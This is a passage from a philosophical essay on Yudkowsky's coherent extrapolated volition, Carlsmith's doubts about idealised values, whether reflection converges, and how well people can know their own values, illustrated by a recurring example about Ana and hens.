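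*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* points out that people's wishes depend on their way of life. A hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief, while a computer scientist wants to know whether a certain mathematical pattern eventually dies out. With a different upbringing, the hunter might have become a vegetarian mathematician with different wishes, so it is hard to believe that either set is what he "really" wants. Learning can also destroy a desire, since people who already know a film may not want to watch it.

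The film is the easier case. A commenter replies that the improved self is advising the present self, and people happily recommend films they don't want to see again. Another points out that even if what someone wants depends on his circumstances, there can be a fact about what he would want in each. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which circumstances to use for the hunter. Yudkowsky can reduce the problem by giving CEV a more modest task. He expects it to provide something like emergency first aid, and the hunter and the scientist would probably both want their children to survive an epidemic.

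### Minorities, majorities and hens

Yudkowsky bases CEV on the people alive now. Ana might want hens to have a say too. Arbital discusses including mammals and gives several reasons against it, most of which would apply to hens. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve protection, CEV will protect them anyway. Animals' own wishes, once extrapolated, might be very strange. Since strong wishes count for more than weak ones, a few people who care deeply about animals should also be able to outweigh a majority with little interest in hurting them.

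Arbital also argues for leaving animals out because they can't withdraw their support from the project. That seems a poor reason, and Arbital doesn't apply it to small children or remote tribes, whom it includes partly because leaving them out would be unkind. A commenter adds that people could just as well propose including everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence. Giving everyone alive an equal share would sharply reduce the influence of the people who fund, build and regulate AI, so it might not prevent a fight.

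The rule that helps Ana's hens could also help people with terrible wishes. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's argument against one way of combining people's wishes, in which everyone bargains and, if they can't agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose 99 per cent of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, and 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand every resource in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining mustn't start from such a lottery. He adds that anyone who would miss this problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

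A selfish majority would be a different threat. Perhaps 90 per cent of people, however well informed, would approve of a world in which they had rights but could create and torture artificial people. In 2004 Yudkowsky admitted that CEV could produce something like this. He refused to add a bill of rights because it would impose the programmers' own morality, and because he thought that at least three of any ten rights he wrote would be wrong. At most, he would let someone review the result and approve or reject it.

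Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the extrapolated volition of the machine's builders could accept or reject everyone else's. If it rejected the result, the machine would try again without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. A second rejection would stop the project. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has, even though the proposal was meant to avoid giving them special power.

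The likelihood of a cruel result depends on people's underlying character. People now often use "CEV" to mean one person's idealised wishes. Using the term this way, Habryka (2026) argues in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that even most people we call evil would create a good world. He thinks rulers commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and would not need to once they were secure. Commenters reply that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that a zealot might still want sinners to suffer after he stopped believing in God. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), one reader guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy. Nobody in the debate has evidence about what such people would want after long reflection.

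### Does CEV explain how people grow wiser?

Knowing more and thinking faster don't obviously make anyone wiser. Someone who cares only about winning arguments might use the extra knowledge and speed to win more of them. CEV therefore needs some criterion for which changes in a person count as growth.

Arbital recognises that the machine can't simply predict what people will think in a thousand years, because by then they might have damaged their own minds while trying to improve them. It should count only certain kinds of change, such as learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better.

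Yudkowsky also notes that it would be circular to ask what Fred would mean by "wisdom" if he were wiser. He proposes asking instead what Fred would mean by it if he knew more and thought faster, then improving Fred by that standard and asking again. The process has to start from Fred as he is, and each step takes the extrapolated Fred further from the actual one.

This procedure finds out what Fred would come to call wisdom, and it avoids the circle. But if the man who loves winning arguments starts out believing that only weak people listen, he may choose a standard of wisdom that excludes listening, and each further step may take him further from listening. Contact with other people, or his own wish to be better if he has one, might correct him. Without these, the procedure doesn't guarantee that he grows wiser in any sense the rest of us would recognise.

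Arbital concedes that even "know more" is a complicated and value-laden phrase. It suggests first building a machine that can work out what its makers mean, then telling it to carry out CEV. That would help if the makers had a clear idea of growing wiser that they couldn't put into words, but not if they had no clear idea for the machine to find.

### An evolutionary starting point

Dearnaley finds CEV too loosely defined to rely on, and in late 2025 he proposed starting from evolutionary psychology instead. On his account, human values are the preferences about outcomes that people have because of how they evolved. These include a liking for flowers and mild weather, and the sense of fairness that lets people live in large groups. A researcher can study these preferences without settling any question in moral philosophy. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but they don't rank every possible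 outcome, so societies are free to choose different balances between liberty and solidarity.

A commenter objects that people also evolved to seek dominance and to favour their own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a recent and unusual development. Dearnaley answers that he means only the evolved preferences that nearly everyone shares, and that his definition doesn't cover the rest. But nearly everyone may share some degree of tribalism, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

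Dearnaley's proposal also still needs something like CEV, as he acknowledges. People evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and many now eat so much of them that they develop diabetes. Evolutionary psychology can explain the craving but doesn't determine whether a machine should satisfy it. For such cases, he would have the machine discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. He would limit this extrapolation rather than continue it until their answers converged or diverged.

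## Does idealisation lead to a single answer?

Dearnaley would stop extrapolating early, and Yudkowsky would have a machine leave people's options open wherever its predictions diverged. Divergence is a more serious problem for idealising subjectivists, who think things are good for a person because she would want them after ideal reflection. If two equally good ways of reflecting would leave Ana wanting different things, then on their view nothing determines which of those things is good for her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had treated idealising subjectivism as roughly his best guess about value, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he argues that it probably can't provide the single authoritative standard that some of its supporters hope for.

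### Nothing to check the answer against

Carlsmith describes a robot called Clippy that has "maximise paperclips" written in a particular slot in its code. Someone could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to see whether its values had changed. But anyone who can read the slot can learn what Clippy values without idealising it. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits, though he allows that some may disagree. Idealisation has to turn that tangle into definite values, so we can't test a way of idealising Ana by checking whether it preserved her values. If her brain did store her wants separately from her reasoning, part of the problem would disappear.

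Subjectivists deny that there is an independent truth about value, so on their view nobody can check the result of idealisation against one, as people can check the watch in Enoch's example against the time. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares this to making a map with no territory, where the true map is whichever one the mapmaker would end up drawing. Yet subjectivists still need a principle that counts changes in values caused by reflection and excludes those caused by a blow to the head.

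### Galaxy Joe and the novel

Many philosophers idealise people by giving them "full information". This is a bigger change than it sounds, because, as Carlsmith points out, no human brain could hold so much. He imagines a descendant of himself, Galaxy Joe, who has a brain the size of a galaxy. In Galaxy Joe's favourite world, light bounces between tiny mirrored machines that compute things no human has concepts for. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The original Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

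Joe would agree with an enhanced version of himself if he went through the same enhancement, but he can't tell whether it would show him something precious or replace his values with an alien's. Rosati worried that such an advisor wouldn't be the same person. Carlsmith thinks a subjectivist could accept that if the advisor developed from the person in the right way, but it is difficult to say what the right way is.

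In his other main example, which involves no superhuman minds, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. He now thinks it would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would think he had finally understood how to live. His ideal self will be an egoist if it has to read everything. Anyone who lets it skip this book has to explain why, without assuming that altruism is better.

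One might distrust any influence that would work whatever its content. If a fiery speaker could persuade Ana of anything, she shouldn't treat his success with one claim as a reason to believe it. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel may persuade people only because of what it says, in which case this test gives no reason to distrust it.

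### Can the facts pick a procedure?

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for idealising someone. We could ignore her attitudes, let her present attitudes decide, or let her idealised attitudes decide.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that would suit everyone. One argument for it is that it prevents mistakes about means. Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. Most cases that interest idealisers are different, because the person may already know the relevant facts. Ernesto will die under a boulder unless he cuts off his own hand, but he can't bring himself to do it. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. In each case, someone has to decide which of the person's conflicting attitudes should take priority.

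Another argument is that once Ana knows everything, she has no reason to hesitate, because she has nothing left to learn. Carlsmith finds this somewhat compelling, but he doubts that knowing everything would settle much. If the facts Ana has now don't determine how she should weigh a hen's suffering against her dinner, the full set of facts won't either. Learning more might still change how she weighs them, as watching a film of a poultry farm could. But then the result may depend on how she learns the facts, which the facts themselves don't determine.

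Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it knew everything. Someone could presumably turn an ant into a vast intelligence, but it would be odd to treat the result as an authority on what the ant really valued. Similarly, someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would not want to consult a superintelligence made from the dog. Carlsmith calls this a hazy worry rather than a precise objection. One reply is that people, unlike ants, often wonder what they would think if they knew more. But this reply makes the authority of information depend on a person's attitude to it.

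Most theories also require the ideal self to be calm, imaginative or free of bias. In a field with independent answers, we could check whether calm people make fewer errors. With idealised values, what counts as an error depends on which procedure we choose, so Carlsmith asks why calm judgements should count for more than heated ones. Standards borrowed from other fields may lack their original justification. Physicists, for example, favour simple theories because they expect them to be true, and that reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about value.

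Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill add a more general objection in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything is objectively right or wrong, so it would be strange for them to believe in an objectively correct way to reflect.

### Can the person pick it?

Perhaps calm matters because Ana trusts herself more when she is calm. Rosati's proposal relies on this kind of trust, as does the clause about "the people we wished we were" in Yudkowsky's. But Ana's views about how to reflect may conflict as much as her views about chicken. On Monday she might trust a version of herself who had lived on a farm, and on Tuesday one who had read only the figures. Carlsmith compares her to a group that can't agree on how to vote and decides to settle the matter by voting in the best way. Her choice might depend on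 the weather or on which books she had read, and so might her answer if we asked which of her moods to trust.

It also isn't clear why her views about reflection should overrule her other attitudes, much as Watson saw no reason for higher-order desires to overrule other desires.

The most serious problem is that if Ana's present attitudes determine the right procedure, she can't be mistaken about it. Suppose she favours a strict form of reflection, then learns that it would make her stop caring about her family. She could reasonably treat this as evidence against that procedure. Other people might choose procedures that fixed their beliefs at the start and left them permanently deceived. We want to say that they wouldn't choose these if they knew better, but on this view, what they would choose then is irrelevant.

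A defender could let Ana revise her procedure in light of its results, as people revise principles in reflective equilibrium. That seems closer to how people think. But someone still has to decide how bad a result must be before she gives up the procedure, and different thresholds could lead her to different values.

### Two procedures that both win approval

The remaining option is to use the procedure that Ana would choose if she were idealised. This is circular unless we say how to idealise her before she chooses. We can avoid the circle by asking only whether a person who has been through a procedure would choose it again, but opposed procedures can both pass this test.

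Suppose Ana could reflect on eating chicken in either of two ways. In the farm procedure, she lives among hens for a year and treats her feelings about them as evidence. In the desk procedure, she reads reports about the same hens and treats her feelings as bias.

| After this procedure | Ana's view of eating chicken | Her view of the farm procedure | Her view of the desk procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
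| Farm | Wrong | It taught her what matters | It hid what matters |
| Desk | Acceptable | It made her sentimental | It cleared her head |

Each procedure produces an Ana who approves of it. If we required both Anas to approve of a procedure, neither procedure would pass. We could ask the present Ana to choose between the procedures, but then the choice would again depend on her present attitudes.

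Carlsmith thinks almost any procedure could pass, because people who acquire new values tend to approve of whatever gave them those values. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could describe the experience as seeing the light.

We could add more checks, perhaps by having ten copies of Ana think for a thousand years while another ten approve every step. Carlsmith asks why we shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, since a longer process might find mistakes that a shorter one missed. The theorist can't stop when the advice is good enough, because the output is supposed to define what is good for Ana.

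### Do the paths meet?

The choice of procedure would matter much less if every sensible procedure led to the same values. Carlsmith leaves this open, but he guesses that the results of one person's reflection would depend a fair amount on where it started. In ordinary life, chance events can shape a person's values. Someone might meet a woman who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and fall in with libertarians. An ideal self would eventually read everything, but what it read first could still affect how it interpreted the rest. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a 2013 discussion, includes the suggestion that a person might keep changing views without ever settling on one.

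Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people may agree today because they have reflected so little.

Whether long reflection separates people depends on whether something keeps drawing their values back towards a common point. By analogy, if two walkers start together and take each one-metre step in a random direction, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 141 metres apart after 10,000. But if they both go a tenth of the way back towards the same tree before each step, they will typically be only about three metres apart, however long they walk.

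Moorhouse and MacAskill think a shared human nature is too weak to make people's values converge. They imagine two people who both come to believe that only happiness matters and that it should be maximised. The two would still have to agree on exactly what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They could also differ in how they reflect, such as how much weight they give to intuition and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that humans, aliens and AIs would all tend to converge, or that almost nobody would, than that humans would converge only with one another. Broad convergence would need something in the world that draws very different minds to the same view, such as much better arguments for it, or experiences so good that anyone who had them would recognise their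 value.

Their argument is mainly about whether different people would agree closely enough to want nearly the same future for the universe. Two versions of Ana would start with the same memories and feelings, and they could agree about chicken even if they disagreed about the future of the universe. But they could also differ in how they weighed intuition against theory, so the argument gives some reason to expect that one person could reach different answers by different paths.

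Simulations by Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that having more material for reflection can make a single answer less likely. When their simulated thinkers had intuitions about more cases, they usually ended up with more different equilibria, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to revise in different ways. Most of these simulations assigned the intuitions at random, though, so they show what happens when intuitions follow no pattern. Intuitions that followed a pattern did help the thinkers converge, but only when they had few intuitions.

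Even perfect convergence might not be enough. Carlsmith imagines an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All the versions would then agree, but perhaps only because they had fallen into the same trap. Subjectivists would find it hard to explain why it was a trap, since on their view the captured selves have nothing to be wrong about.

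### Settling for partial agreement

Carlsmith more modestly suggests tolerating some vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Similarly, a person's possible ideal selves may disagree about a great deal and still agree on some things. Carlsmith doubts that any remotely plausible version of himself would want to torture cats or spend everything he had on eating bricks. If so, these would be mistakes for him, whichever version counts.

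Suppose we had a hundred plausible ideal versions of Ana. All of them object to tormenting hens for fun, but 60 would give up chicken and 40 would go on eating it. We could then say that tormenting hens is bad by her idealised values, and that those values don't settle whether she should eat chicken. A majority vote wouldn't settle it either, because the count depends on how we chose the hundred. If we included more Anas who had lived on farms, the 60 might become 80.

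Some evidence suggests that one person's possible equilibria usually have something in common. In Freivogel's simulations, only 8 of 30,879 individual runs produced a set of equilibria in which every sentence under discussion was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in another. This is encouraging, but the topics had only seven sentences each, and many starting points led to just one equilibrium.

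Carlsmith's approach keeps much of what people wanted from idealisation, including the possibility of being wrong about one's own values, but it has two limits. First, someone has to decide which ideal selves are plausible, and if we exclude the brick-eaters because of what they want, we are relying on our present values. Second, the approach confirms that Ana shouldn't torment hens, which she already knew, but helps her least where she is most uncertain.

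### Small steps

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Carlsmith's essay, agrees that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of goodness but defends it as a rule of thumb. He argues that people who are busy preventing disasters or competing with each other are in a bad position to work out what is good. They could imagine versions of themselves without these pressures and trust those versions to decide how to improve further. Each version would have to approve the next small step.

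This is better than asking whether the person a procedure produces approves of it. The farm procedure could no longer pass just because the resulting Ana was pleased with it, since the present Ana would have to approve the first step. Carlsmith thinks this is a reasonable process to defer to. Christiano accepts that even the early steps involve value judgments, because they could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. He also expects the method to become much less useful once it has fixed the most obvious and urgent problems.

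Small, acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable change. Ana might approve of becoming a slightly different Ana, who approves of a further change, and so on until the last Ana would horrify the first. Stuart Armstrong's story *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) follows this pattern. As he summarises it in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, a somewhat altruistic being makes a series of perfectly rational improvements to itself and ends up destroying all life.

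We could let the original person veto the final result, but that would also prevent good changes. Before he met Jim, Huckleberry Finn might well have vetoed any version of himself who thought it right to help a runaway slave. Limiting the number of steps would prevent the worst surprises, though any limit would be arbitrary. Christiano's method is therefore a sensible way to begin reflecting, but it doesn't guarantee a good result.

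### A temporary theory?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, asked Carlsmith whether idealising subjectivism might be a placeholder until people understand morality better. When people knew much less about mathematics and science, they might have said they should believe whatever an idealised version of themselves would believe. That would have been a poor account of mathematics, but perhaps useful until they had a better one.

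Carlsmith replied that he used to think of the view in a similar way. If there are independent values and reflection always finds them, following reflection works. If reflection doesn't always find them, it is still the best method available. If idealised attitudes create value, following them is right by definition. He now doubts the assumption behind all three cases, that "do your idealisation procedure" refers to one definite thing.

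Dai is less willing to draw conclusions from such failures. In a related exchange about whether there are objective values, Dai says that a theory's lack of an answer to a question is only weak evidence that no answer exists, because people may not be clever enough to have found it. The same caution seems right here, because Carlsmith shows that the known ways of choosing a procedure have serious problems, not that every way must fail. But until somebody discovers a better procedure, Ana has to begin with an imperfect one, and the placeholder theory doesn't specify which.

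### Choosing instead of discovering

Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. Suppose that Ana should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and that she now has it. To work out what she should do, she has to know what she would do. But she would try to do what she should, so she will keep going in a circle unless she simply decides. Carlsmith notes that this problem doesn't affect every version of the theory. If idealised desires are what count, Ana may just find that she has them, without deciding anything.

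Carlsmith also describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend doesn't have to obey that self. Even if he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, he can choose how to respond to that fact about himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would refuse to follow their reflective selves in far milder cases. For example, someone buying his partner a birthday present might think that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he could no longer justify giving his partner's interests special importance, but he might buy the present anyway.

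Carlsmith still finds imagined selves useful as advisors. He sometimes pictures a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives as vividly as his own. He trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost made copies of itself and founded a civilisation, he would trust its early conclusions more than its later, stranger ones. Eventually, judging whether the ghosts had gone wrong would be more like making a decision than finding a fact.

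A commenter replies that nobody can choose between ghosts from a neutral position. Ana's choice of advisors would depend on her upbringing and her mood, just as her choice of procedure did. Carlsmith agrees that different ghosts would still give different advice, but he argues that Ana can take responsibility for her decision without assuming that some group of ghosts already defines the right answer.

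But he admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. He says only that it doesn't leave the chooser indifferent, as a choice between two identical tins of soup would. This is a weak safeguard, because if Ana were hungry, she might choose to stop caring about hens and feel strongly about it. If her choice created the value, it would be hard to say that she had made a mistake, and leaving room for mistakes was a main reason for idealising.

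One way to keep that room would be to let choice settle only the questions on which a person's plausible ideal selves disagree. Ana then couldn't make tormenting hens right by choosing it, but she could decide for herself how much chicken to give up. Carlsmith wouldn't accept this restriction, because he thinks his friend could reject the Voldemort even if every procedure led to him.

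## Can anyone know their values with certainty?

Whether Ana discovers her values or chooses some of them, she has to put them into words before she can explain them or check a decision against them. A single word can cover several values, as Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) show in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Their example is honesty. One person who values honesty pays attention to how his words feel in his body and whether he can stand behind them. Another watches for ways a listener might misread her, and a third cares most about the strength of his evidence.

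All three would tick "honesty" on a questionnaire, but they may respond differently when a friend asks whether her first novel is any good. The man who goes by how his words feel may tell her that it bored him. The woman who worries about being misread may choose her words so that the friend doesn't hear "give up writing". The man who cares about evidence may refuse to judge after reading only one chapter.

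New cases also expose gaps in a description of someone's values. Ana's "I should eat less meat" doesn't settle whether she should eat chicken grown from cells without killing a hen. She could add a sentence about that, but it might not settle whether she should eat oysters. Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, gives the example of a man who says he likes poetry, which could mean that he writes it for an hour every day, reads Byron for two hours a week, or reads only his girlfriend's poems. Turchin thinks a complete description of a person's values would end up reproducing the whole brain. Ana needs only enough detail for the decisions she will face, but she can't list those in advance.

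A clear description of someone's values may still be false. Ana might write that she cares about hens when her real motive is to avoid her vegetarian sister's disapproval. To tell whether she has made this mistake, she needs some idea of what would make the description true.

### What would make a description true?

Turchin argues that values are useful descriptions of people, not things inside them. He compares a person to a mountain with several summits, which observers could count as one, two or three mountains depending on how closely they look. Like Carlsmith, he thinks no separate part of the brain holds a person's values. He also cites a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson watched seminary students pass a man lying in their path on the way to give a talk. About 10 per cent of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63 per cent of those with time to spare. Both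 groups presumably had much the same values, so the students' values did little to predict who would stop.

Turchin and Denkenberger compared the theories of 22 researchers in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*. Some of these researchers treat values as hidden in the brain, while others think they appear only in behaviour such as choosing or approving. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that the nature of human values is hard to define because several of these theories have good support.

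But observers who disagree about the number of mountains would still be wrong to call the place a plain. The hurried students show that values compete with other influences, but the values can still exist. One of Turchin's examples seems to need real values. A man wants a cake and wants just as strongly to keep to his diet, so he does nothing, and someone who watches only his behaviour gets no clue about either value. If the man's values were only ways of describing what he does, it is hard to see how an observer could miss them. Turchin could reply that they describe processes in the man's brain. Some descriptions of those processes would then be more accurate than others, so Ana could still be right or wrong about herself, though perhaps not in fine detail.

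John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI safety, observe that people talk as if their values were a hidden fact they could be wrong about, as in "I thought I wanted that, but I tried it and it was pretty dull". In their account, people learn about their values much as they learn about anything else, using feelings of reward as evidence. For example, a diner enjoys a dish called escamoles and concludes that it is good. When he learns that escamoles are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Later he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever he valued, so he partly restores his first opinion.

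This kind of reasoning is sound when two causes could explain the same evidence. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of nights, a sprinkler comes on at random on half of all nights, and either one wets the pavement. The pavement is wet on 60 per cent of mornings, so if it is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.2/0.6, or 33 per cent. If a neighbour says the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to 20 per cent. The diner's inborn aversion similarly explains his disgust, so the disgust is weaker evidence about his values.

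Wentworth and Lorell admit that people could reason like this even if there were no real values to find. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television. The apple exists only on the screen, but a viewer can predict that a spot on it will still be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, she will think the television is faulty, not that half the apple has become a blue square.

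A commenter objects that if there is no real apple, nothing makes the blue half a fault rather than part of the picture. Suppose a man who loves singing finds it meaningless while he is ill. He could say that the illness is distorting his feelings, or that he values singing only when he is well, and both accounts fit everything he has felt. One reply is that such uncertainty is ordinary. In a standard statistical model of a gas, someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be very slightly unsure of the temperature. But physicists who start from different reasonable assumptions will arrive at almost the same temperature, whereas people who start from different assumptions about the singer can reach opposite conclusions about what he values. The objection therefore seems right about such cases, though it is weaker when nearly all of a person's feelings are consistent.

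Another possibility is that reflection partly creates the values it seems to reveal. Philosophers have had a similar debate about belief. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about the world, not your own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes an objection from Nishi Shah and David Velleman that thinking about the question may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Similarly, when Ana asks herself whether hens matter, she thinks about hens and may come away with a view she didn't have before. Finding the words can also change what she thinks. Salje argued in 2025 that some thoughts first occur to people in a form they can't grasp, and that people trying to express them create new thoughts they can grasp.

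Reflection can't make a value all by itself, though, because valuing also takes lasting tendencies to act and feel, which a person can't produce just by deciding. A man might sincerely conclude after serious thought that he values learning the piano, then never feel any wish to play, and his conclusion would be wrong. More plausibly, reflection settles questions that a person's feelings leave open, such as how many roast dinners Ana would give up for a hen. Even then, she can't be certain of her answer straight away, because its truth depends partly on what she does and feels over the following months.

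### What stands in the way of certainty

An observer can't be certain of someone's revealed values because behaviour underdetermines them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that opposite wants can produce the same behaviour, so the observer has to add an assumption. Armstrong has suggested assuming that regret shows what a person really wanted. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a disorder could make someone regret every choice, in which case his regrets would reveal nothing about his preferences. The assumption is still sensible for most people.

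Ana seems to be in a better position to know what she endorses. *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025) remarks that if a friend tells you he thinks there is beer in the fridge, it would be pedantic to ask how he knows that he thinks so. But values are harder to know than passing thoughts like this one. *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* describes the philosopher Quassim Cassam as pessimistic about "substantial" self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character and values.

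Philosophers call a person infallible about a mental state if she can't be wrong in thinking she is in it, and omniscient if she can't be in it without knowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers now think that people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states. In its example, Kate believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, but she actually trusts her. Kate therefore thinks she has an attitude that she lacks, and doesn't know about the one she has.

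In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people choosing among identical products explained their preference by the product's quality, when its position had apparently made the difference. Wilson later conceded that such studies concern only unconscious causes, and that people have privileged access to conscious ones. The finding is therefore better evidence that Ana could be wrong about why she holds a value than that she could be wrong about holding it. But the reason is often part of the value, as it would be if she were really acting for her sister's approval. She may also defend the wrong reason fluently, as people did in the choice blindness experiments.

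Eric Schwitzgebel, who surveyed ethicists about eating meat, is more pessimistic. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he argues that people make serious mistakes even about their current experience, even when they reflect carefully. In one example, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but she is right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. One might object that he was too defensive to judge well, but Schwitzgebel replies that such distortions are probably present whenever people judge their own emotions, which makes those judgments less reliable. In *Self-Ignorance* (2010), he adds that most people know very little about their most morally important attitudes.

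Richard Moran (2001) gives a different account of self-knowledge in *Authority and Estrangement*. In his view, when Ana says hens matter, she is normally making up her mind about hens, not reporting something she has observed in herself. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* summarises his view that such knowledge is immediate, authoritative and not based on evidence. If Ana had to infer her attitude from clues, as a stranger would, Moran would say she was alienated from it.

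This explains why Ana's word about what she endorses counts for more than an observer's, since the judgment is hers to make. But her authority is mainly over what she judges now. To know whether her conclusion will still guide her when she is hungry, she needs evidence, such as what happened last week. Shimamura, in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, also argues that Moran and others have failed to extend Evans's method from beliefs to desires, because either they don't explain why people have authority about their desires or their method doesn't really direct attention outwards.

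Inference can be a sensible way to learn what one wants. In an example from Krista Lawlor, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come to mind. She doesn't know whether this is a real longing or a daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. She could be mistaken, but it would be harsh to call her alienated from her own desires because she used inference to identify one.

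Introspection helps even less with idealised values, because Ana may not hold them yet. Someone with enough computing power might predict where one form of reflection would lead her. But if equally good forms of reflection would lead her to different values, there may be no single fact for anyone to be certain about.

### Knowledge without certainty

People may still know what they value without being certain of it. Ben knows where his car is, even though someone could have stolen it since he parked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that perhaps the most widely accepted view is that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge from experience but not necessarily certain.

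Schwitzgebel grants that some judgments about experience are very hard to get wrong. If you look at a bright red object in good light and judge that you are having an experience of red, you are almost certainly right. But he thinks you could still be wrong, since you might be dreaming and make the judgment without having the experience. He thinks judgments that can't be wrong are trivial. If Ana thinks "I am thinking about hens", she makes it true by thinking it, but she learns nothing about whether she cares about them.

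Researchers have difficulty measuring how reliable introspection is because they have no independent way to identify many of the states people report. They can identify pain from a brain scan, for example, only because they have already matched scans to what people said they felt. Alvin Goldman therefore concludes that we can only check whether introspective reports are consistent with each other and with other sources. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that Ana would be trying to fit together her reports, her behaviour and what her friends have noticed. The check doesn't always resolve disagreements. After Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt carefully studied introspective reports together, Hurlburt remained optimistic about introspection while Schwitzgebel remained sceptical.

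Ana can be more confident about some things she doesn't value. She may not know how much a hen's comfort matters to her, but she can be very sure that she doesn't want hens to suffer for its own sake. That rules out only one description of her values, so she has less to get wrong. One clear case can also be enough to reject a description. Suppose a man thinks he values never saying anything false, but he lies to protect a surprise party and sees nothing to regret. He can reject that description, although no number of truthful answers would have proved it. He still has to judge that the lie wasn't a lapse, so even the rejection isn't completely certain.

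Other negative claims are much less secure. Schwitzgebel was wrong when he said he wasn't angry, and many people care a great deal about what the neighbours think while saying they don't. A negative claim is safest when a person's behaviour, feelings and considered judgments all support it and she has no motive to fool herself.

People may be able to live by their values without knowing them very well. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, John Doris accepts that people are remarkably ignorant of themselves, but argues that they can still realise their values by talking and working things out with others. A friend might notice that Ana skips the chicken only when her sister comes to dinner.

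### Can a richer description close the gap?

Klingefjord and colleagues try to describe values more precisely by recording what people pay attention to when they choose. They count something only if the person considers attending to it part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. It has to be open for the meal to happen, but she cherishes intimacy, so only her attention to intimacy expresses a value.

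Each "values card" has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. One card about honesty lists doubts that come from the limits of one's methods. Another lists precise phrasings that help a listener engage with what the speaker means. Two people who say they value honesty can compare cards to see whether they mean the same thing.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as when a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. If people replied with a slogan, the chatbot could ask about choices they had made or about someone they admired. It then drafted a card for them to edit. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card, and 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. People who had started with slogans were as satisfied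 as everyone else.

The cards capture something that one-word answers leave out, but a person can recognise herself in a well-written card that is wrong about her, and the trial didn't compare the cards with what people did afterwards. The team also tested whether the cards applied beyond the question that had produced them. Participants choosing which values would be wise for their own question picked cards written for it 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. It could also mean that many of them are broad enough to suit almost any question, which would make them less useful for deciding a particular one.

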